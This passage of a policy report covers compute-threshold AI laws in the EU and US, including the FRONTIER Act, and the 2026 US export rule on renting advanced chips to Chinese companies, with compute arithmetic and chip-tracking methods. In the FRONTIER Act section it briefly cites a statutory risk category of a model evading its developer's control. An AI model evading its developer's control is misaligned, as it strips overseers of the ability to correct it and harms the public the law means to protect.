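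How far governments should rely on the projection therefore depends on the measure. A duty to report large training runs, or a budget for a testing institute, does little damage if growth is slower than expected, and a government can cut it back. A permanent ban or a fixed limit on compute would do far more damage if the forecast were wrong, and would need evidence of actual dangers, which compute projections don't provide. Scharre makes a similar distinction about the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the Biden administration set in 2023. Nobody knew of a specific hazard at that level when the administration chose it. The threshold was meant to help find out whether there was one, so that later regulators would have more evidence.

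## Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute

The Biden administration's reporting threshold lasted fifteen months, but lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington have since written similar thresholds into statutes and bills. Companies need to know whether a law covers a model, preferably before they finish training it. Nobody can measure a model's abilities at that stage, but a compute threshold is workable because developers know roughly how many operations they plan to use.

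### From an executive order to statutes

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the Department of Commerce if they were training or planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, the security of their model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, though AlphaFold used far less than that. Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, so he could issue the order without a vote in Congress. President Trump could therefore revoke it the same way, and did so on his first day in office in January 2025.

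The European Union set a threshold ten times lower in legislation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and number of users. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

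In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the compute threshold but imposes much lighter duties. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

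New York's RAISE Act, as amended after its passage, is similar. It applies to developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois had also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, by the time the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of a draft federal law that appeared in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, which explains a later federal bill by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes.

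| Rule | Compute threshold | Test of company size | Enforcer | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | None | Department of Commerce | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | State attorney general | January 2026 |
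| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending, in tiers | US and state attorneys general | Not passed |

Utah's HB 286, a bill with the same two numbers, did not pass. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the Trump administration wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The sponsor was a Republican, so the dispute over these laws does not simply follow party lines.

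### The European timetable

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or border control, and a model with thousands of possible uses didn't fit the categories. Member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its own position in June 2023, and negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in the final talks that December.

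Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the governments approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement therefore began five years and three months after the proposal. At Scharre's doubling time of seven months, the compute used in the largest training runs grows more than 500-fold in that time, and about 23-fold between the agreement on the threshold and the first day the Commission could fine anyone. Actual growth over the second period seems to have been close to that. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 20 times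 as much.

The delay had one advantage, because a quick vote on the 2021 text would have produced a law that overlooked the most important AI products of the following years. The negotiators also let the Commission change the compute threshold without a new Act, so the long legislative process is less of a problem for the threshold than for the rest of the law, provided that the Commission uses this power.

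### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

No federal statute has replaced Biden's order. In June 2026 Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The safety rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act.

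The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It divides developers into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers in each higher tier also have the duties of the tier below.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
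|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Public report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The reports on internal use would cover models that rules starting at release miss, since a company may use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. Large developers would have to send a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a summary of their assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use, at least every three months unless both sides agree on another schedule. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people,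 or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists are a model helping with weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. California's law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, uses the same two figures in its definition.

From these summaries, the government would learn only what a company had found and chosen to emphasise. For very large developers, the bill would also require the licensed organisation to examine internal use, with access to unredacted records, and to report at least every six months. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for 45 days, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10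 million a day.

Little of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill's introduction and referral to committee on 23 July. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the package could be combined for a floor vote in December. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

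The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The main change in Trahan's revision would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Politico also described new disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January will lapse. Even if the next Congress passed the July text quickly, large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so the main duties would probably not apply before 2028.

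### Estimating whether a model crosses the threshold

A simple rule of thumb gives the training compute C of a language model from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

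6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one. The same formula gives a very different result for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters in total but divides them into groups and uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens:

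6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 therefore used a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. Despite their similar capabilities, the EU presumes that only Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk, though the Commission can designate V3 separately.

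The formula works best for pre-training. It leaves out the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which developers have to add separately. Developers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed the chips sustained. Either method is precise enough for a model several times above or below the threshold. For a model within perhaps 20 or 30 percent of the threshold, the result may depend on which operations the developer counts, so regulators need to specify which ones count.

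### What growth does to a fixed threshold

As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold, so a rule that at first covered a few giant companies will eventually cover fairly small ones. At the cost per FLOP Scharre uses for GPT-4, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $24 million in 2022. At his rate of chip improvement, the same run would cost about $6 million in 2026 and $3 million in 2028.

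Better algorithms also make models below the threshold more capable. A capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would need about 5 × 10²⁴ three years later at Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, or 10²⁵ at the slower rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The law therefore covers a growing number of models that are unremarkable for their time, but it can miss models as capable as those its drafters had in mind.

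Kumar and Manning, working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast how many models would cross each threshold. They started with the total compute available for AI worldwide. Historical data suggested that training compute would grow 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast of AI computing suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they called subjective, and got a median of about 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40 percent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

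Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, about 90 percent of each year's training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one. They assumed this pattern would continue. They let the largest model's share of training compute vary between 5 and 50 percent, because a small share leaves room for many developers near the frontier. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

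| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

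The medians imply that 48 new models will cross the EU threshold during 2028, nearly one a week. A regulator that examined each model closely would need a much larger staff than it needed in early 2025, when about 30 models had crossed in total. The number of models matters less under the American laws because a company with ten large models can cover them all in one safety framework.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and all the observed counts fell within the 90 percent intervals. This provides less support than a test on new data would, because they had used data from those same years to build the model. For 2024, they estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and Epoch AI's data showed 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model from the data. The forecast for 2026 is hard to test without figures for the leading closed models.

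The forecasts also cover a slightly different set of models than a law would. Epoch AI's list includes only notable models, so the true totals are probably higher, and companies that substantially modify someone else's model may add to the number. But some of the models are available only in China, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose AI under the EU's rules. The forecast intervals do not include these uncertainties.

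The last row of the table is for a threshold that moves with the frontier. For instance, a regulator could cover every model trained in the next three months that came within a factor of ten of the largest existing one. The forecast then stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. A factor of about three gives 6 to 8 models, and a factor of about 30 gives 20 to 24. The forecast is stable largely because the method assumes that compute will keep the same distribution relative to the largest run. A moving threshold would still be easier to staff for, but it would release a model from scrutiny because somebody else had trained a bigger one, even though the older model was just as dangerous. A small developer would also need to know the size of a rival's secret training run to find out whether the law applied.

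### Whether the American threshold should move

Scharre considers whether the 10²⁶ threshold should rise, fall or stay where it is. The answer depends on the purpose of the rule, and at his growth rates, different purposes lead to very different thresholds. If the aim is to cover only frontier models, the threshold must keep pace with the largest training runs. Raising it 3.3-fold a year from 2023 would bring it to about 3.5 × 10²⁷ by 2026. That is higher than the rough estimate for Astra, so the rule would probably cover no models.

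If the aim is to control a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Three years of progress would lower it to between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, at or below the EU's current threshold. It would cover more developers every year, including companies with less and less money to pay for compliance. Eventually, enforcement would become impractical, and governments would need defences that don't depend on finding every developer.

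Leaving the threshold unchanged suits a rule meant to gather evidence, as Biden's was. Each year the rule then covers more companies, but reporting costs them little and can show whether a different threshold would be better. The case for a fixed threshold weakens as the duties become more expensive, or if nobody uses the information.

The FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years but would allow officials only to raise the threshold. They would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though those advances are the main reason to lower it. Congress may want to prevent an agency from expanding its own authority, but if a model below the threshold had a catastrophic capability, officials would need a new law to cover it. The EU's approach is better suited to uncertain growth because the Commission can raise or lower the threshold.

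### Compute as a proxy for risk

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for current thresholds to reduce risk. Smaller models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier because of better data and training methods. She also argues that scaling laws predict specific abilities poorly, and finds little justification for the thresholds governments have chosen. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B supports her first point.

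The objection has grown stronger since she wrote. None of these thresholds includes the inference compute that reasoning models rely on, and reinforcement learning helped GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The FRONTIER Act does include operations used for reinforcement learning, but a model below the threshold can still be more dangerous than one above it if it gains more ability from each operation.

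Distillation creates a different gap. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens written by a larger one. The rule of thumb gives 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. The AI Act's preamble also counts the generation of synthetic data as training compute. If the larger model uses 400 billion parameters per token, generating the text takes another 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which brings the total to about half of 10²⁵. An early version of New York's bill, which the New York State Senate published in 2025, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, regardless of its own compute. Such a rule is difficult to enforce when a developer has collected the larger model's answers without permission.

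In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using training compute as a first filter to identify models worth a closer look. They think regulators should base decisions about safeguards on further evidence, especially tests of what a model can do. Compute correlates with capability, and developers can estimate it before training and measure it cheaply, a combination few other measures offer. A rough filter is acceptable because later tests can clear a model that turns out to be harmless.

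This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but it is much less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be tested. The EU has partly solved this problem by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds. The American laws give no regulator a similar power, so they depend more on the compute filter catching the right models. Their threshold is also ten times higher, and a model as efficient as DeepSeek-V3 could become considerably more capable before reaching it. Hooker's criticism seems right about laws that rely on compute alone, while Heim and Koessler's case holds for laws that can also cover models on other grounds.

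### Capability, spending or the whole company

A threshold based on capability would address the danger directly. A law might require special safeguards for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack or give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, however the developer trained it. The difficulty is deciding which developers must test their models. Requiring tests from all of them would burden thousands of harmless projects, and requiring tests from only some would take another criterion to pick them. Test results can also understate what a model can do with better prompting or more inference compute. Capability is therefore a better basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs than for deciding whom the law covers. Some proposals apply this approach to AI systems that automate AI research.

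Spending is easier to verify because companies already keep accounts. A fixed sum also buys more operations as chips get cheaper, so a threshold set in dollars automatically rises in terms of compute. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft put its main duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Their July bill cut the revenue requirement for large developers to $50 million, measured over three years, and added a requirement of $1 billion in AI development spending. The new version could cover a heavily funded laboratory long before the laboratory had a popular product. But a laboratory with almost no revenue would remain in the lowest tier even if it spent $5 billion, because developers must meet both requirements. Dropping the revenue requirement would cover such laboratories without affecting small companies.

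Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and argue that the law should regulate the company as a whole. The law could apply once a company's total spending on AI research and development passes a set amount, and it would cover the company's security, internal use of AI and management as well as its individual models. This fits how the leading developers now work, since they train many related models, use them to improve one another and increase their abilities after the original training run. A company could not avoid its duties by keeping each model just below a compute threshold.

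The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach, since its upper tiers regulate a developer's safety framework and management. However, the Act applies only once a developer has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that spent $10 billion on several models of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each would have no duties under it. Congress could avoid this by covering any company that passed either a compute threshold or a spending threshold.

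Company-wide rules have the opposite weakness to capability tests, because they do little to cover a small group that builds one dangerous model cheaply, or that downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. Governments would need to deal with those cases through designation powers like the EU's, or through defences outside the AI industry.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53. According to Counsel Stack, the criteria it must consider include how simple it is to determine which companies are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold is simple to apply but hard for outsiders to verify now that developers keep their training runs secret. Audited spending is reasonably easy to apply and verify, though it is a less direct guide to danger. A sensible law would use spending or compute to identify the companies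 that must report and test their models, and use the test results to decide what further safeguards to require.

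## The 2026 US rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies

A compute threshold binds only developers that a government can fine, and it depends on their own count of their operations. Controls on chips can also affect developers abroad. Most advanced AI chips depend on American designs or technology, and the US government claims authority over them wherever they are. Since 2022 it has stopped Chinese companies from buying the best ones, but many have rented the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule against large-scale renting, which took effect three days later. To enforce it, BIS must find out where the chips are and who is using them.

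### From buying chips to renting them

BIS first restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. The limits depended partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, so a manufacturer could stay within them by slowing the connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the limits. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced interconnect speed with performance density, the computing power per unit of chip area. BIS also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries through which chips might reach China.

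The 2023 rule barred exporters from sending chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't mention renting. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

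In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the whole trade. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences worldwide, covered the weights of some advanced models, and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the quota for a country was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and a country could double it by making certain commitments to the US government. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS warned about rented compute at the same time. That warning concerned military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and ordinary commercial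 renting continued.

The administration then loosened the controls on sales. President Trump said in December 2025 that China could buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell designs. In January, BIS began to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth (BIS, 2026). Sales to China could not exceed half of the volume sold in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Chinese buyers also had to vet their own remote users (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

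A case in Singapore drew attention to chips that had supposedly stayed outside China. Megaspeed, a data-centre company there, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite, Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell them without a licence. The criminal investigation is still open.

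### What the rule requires

Anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China, Macau or any of more than twenty other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips that a company from elsewhere uses to train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them.

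BIS adds up compute across data centres that share resources and work as a single whole, even if their only link is digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission (National Law Review, 2026). Exporters must warn buyers of this in advance.

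Chip suppliers must do most of the monitoring. They have to obtain information about how a data centre screens its clients, including who owns those clients directly or indirectly, and be able to give it to BIS. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that hides its clients may therefore lose its supply of chips.

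Data centres that were already renting this much compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to continue. BIS will judge each application individually. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. Buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), the first reports were due on 1 December.

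The rule also limits how factories can certify for themselves that chips designed by Chinese companies and made outside China need no licence. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights.

The legal basis for controlling rented compute is uncertain. BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. However, BIS had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every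 part of the new rule.

### What 12 million TPP can train

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The limit in chips is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so 223 of them exceed the limit, and so do four of the company's standard 72-chip racks. For a cluster of H100s, dividing 12 million by 16 gives a combined speed of 750,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs sustain only part of a chip's peak speed. At 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

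7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This would train a model with 30 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D. The table shows how long the same cluster would take to train larger or better-known models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on a cluster of H100s at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new model matching GPT-4, with 2026 methods | 4 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 2 to 6 weeks |
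| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4, as trained in 2022 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (rough estimate) | 10²⁷ | More than 100 years |

The first row applies Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress and the slower rate from Gundlach and colleagues to GPT-4's original compute. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could cut the times by up to half.

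The limit thus rules out training a frontier model on unlicensed rented chips, but it allows training a useful model, running many small experiments, and adapting models that others have published. As algorithms improve, it will also allow more capable models each year. At those two rates of algorithmic progress, the same cluster could do the work of ten to twenty times as many chips by late 2029. Like a compute threshold, the limit would have to keep falling to restrict the same capability.

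The limit is already low compared with earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence. The limit is also far below what an outsider could detect. The roughly 760 H100s it allows draw about a megawatt before cooling, a small load for a commercial data centre, whereas BIS guidance in 2025 recommended scrutiny of sites above 10 megawatts.

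### What the rule leaves open

The largest gap is in the United States itself. Export law applies to goods that leave the country, so the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, expects the government to clarify this. An American data centre is at least subject to American courts and searches, which makes it easier to investigate than one in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. But the new rule doesn't require its operator to check or report its Chinese customers. Large tenants could keep their compute by moving from Johor to Virginia.

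The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos and other content. An operator needs no licence for compute that it provides exclusively for this purpose, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A recommender and a chatbot can run on the same chips, so an inspector who only counts chips can't tell which one is running. DayOne, which operates the two largest data centres in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a popular short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this company is ByteDance, whose business relies on recommendations.

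The wording of the exception is unclear. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction contradicts the exception by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could correct the contradiction.

A Chinese company might also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated providers. It would have to connect them to use them all in a single training run, which could make them count as linked data centres under the rule. Answering users' questions doesn't require this, since each group of chips can run its own copy of the model. The rule will therefore probably limit the size of training runs more effectively than the total number of chips Chinese companies use to run finished models.

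### Keeping track of chips

Customer checks establish who is renting, but they work only if the data centre still has the chips it bought. A chip registry would address this by recording each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry of this kind in 2024. The monthly reports under the new rule provide a small part of one, giving the product, quantity, TPP, destination and parent companies for exempt shipments to the five countries. But the reports record batches rather than individual chips, so they can't show that a particular chip was resold a year later.

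Malaysia is preparing its own disclosure rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to the country's trade minister, data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Inspectors could then compare the two figures. Running 20,000 H100s takes at least 25 megawatts, so if a company had imported that many for a site that drew only five, most of them would be idle or somewhere else. The mismatch wouldn't prove smuggling, but it would give inspectors a reason to visit the site. A host government can enter a building, which American officials cannot do on their own authority.

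Engineers can test a chip's location directly by timing its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres must satisfy:

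d ≤ 150 × t

Suppose a server in Singapore messages a chip and receives a reply four milliseconds later. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in China, since a reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Real signals are slower because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables seldom run straight, and congestion adds delay. A fast reply therefore rules out distant locations, provided nobody has copied the chip's key into a device near the server, but a slow reply does not show that the chip is far away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area.

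Location checks also require a registry, because an inspector must know which chips should respond to notice when one doesn't. They do not show who uses a chip. An H100 that stays in Johor but is used only by a company in Beijing would pass every location check, so a government that wants to control both smuggling and renting needs to check customers as well as locations.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

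Congress may soon require some of this monitoring by law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders and the responsible committee chairs had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But last year, negotiators dropped a similar measure after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

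The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and includes provisions against remote access to chips in overseas data centres. The bill has changed considerably since it was introduced. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the original version, which gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Lau and colleagues report that a version circulating in November made the ban permanent, while Eastland describes a version in which the ban would last at least 18 months. Addressing remote access in a statute would largely settle the doubt about BIS's legal authority.

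The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, although companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines there with American permission.

The chip industry has opposed mandatory tracking. In March, the trade association of American semiconductor companies called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). That position became harder to defend at the end of November, when Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. Software that a customer agrees to run is easier to introduce than a new security feature in the chip, but probably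 also easier for a determined smuggler to defeat.

### How much denial slows a developer

A developer without access to new chips falls further behind as everyone else's hardware improves. In his 2024 report for CNAS, Scharre projected that an actor denied advanced chips would face training costs about ten times higher by 2027. His rate of hardware progress accounts for much of such a penalty. If one developer had to keep using chips with the price-performance of 2022 while everyone else's doubled every 2.1 years, its cost per operation after five years would be higher by a factor of:

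2^(5/2.1) ≈ 5.2

If another factor doubled the penalty, for example if smuggled chips cost twice the normal price, it would reach tenfold. If hardware improved at the faster rate that Heffernan reports for the period since 2023, the gap from price-performance alone would be about sevenfold.

A tenfold penalty can also be expressed as a delay. At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 28 months, so a developer denied access to the chips would reach that capability 28 months later with the same budget and methods. At the slower rate from Gundlach and colleagues, the delay would be about three years. A large company could shorten the delay by spending more, such as $500 million on a training run that would otherwise cost $50 million, but a small one would have to wait.

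The projection holds only if Chinese developers are denied nearly all newer chips, and they haven't been. They have rented such chips, and BIS approved the sale of H200s. This is one reason Chinese open-weight models have stayed closer to American ones than a tenfold penalty would suggest.

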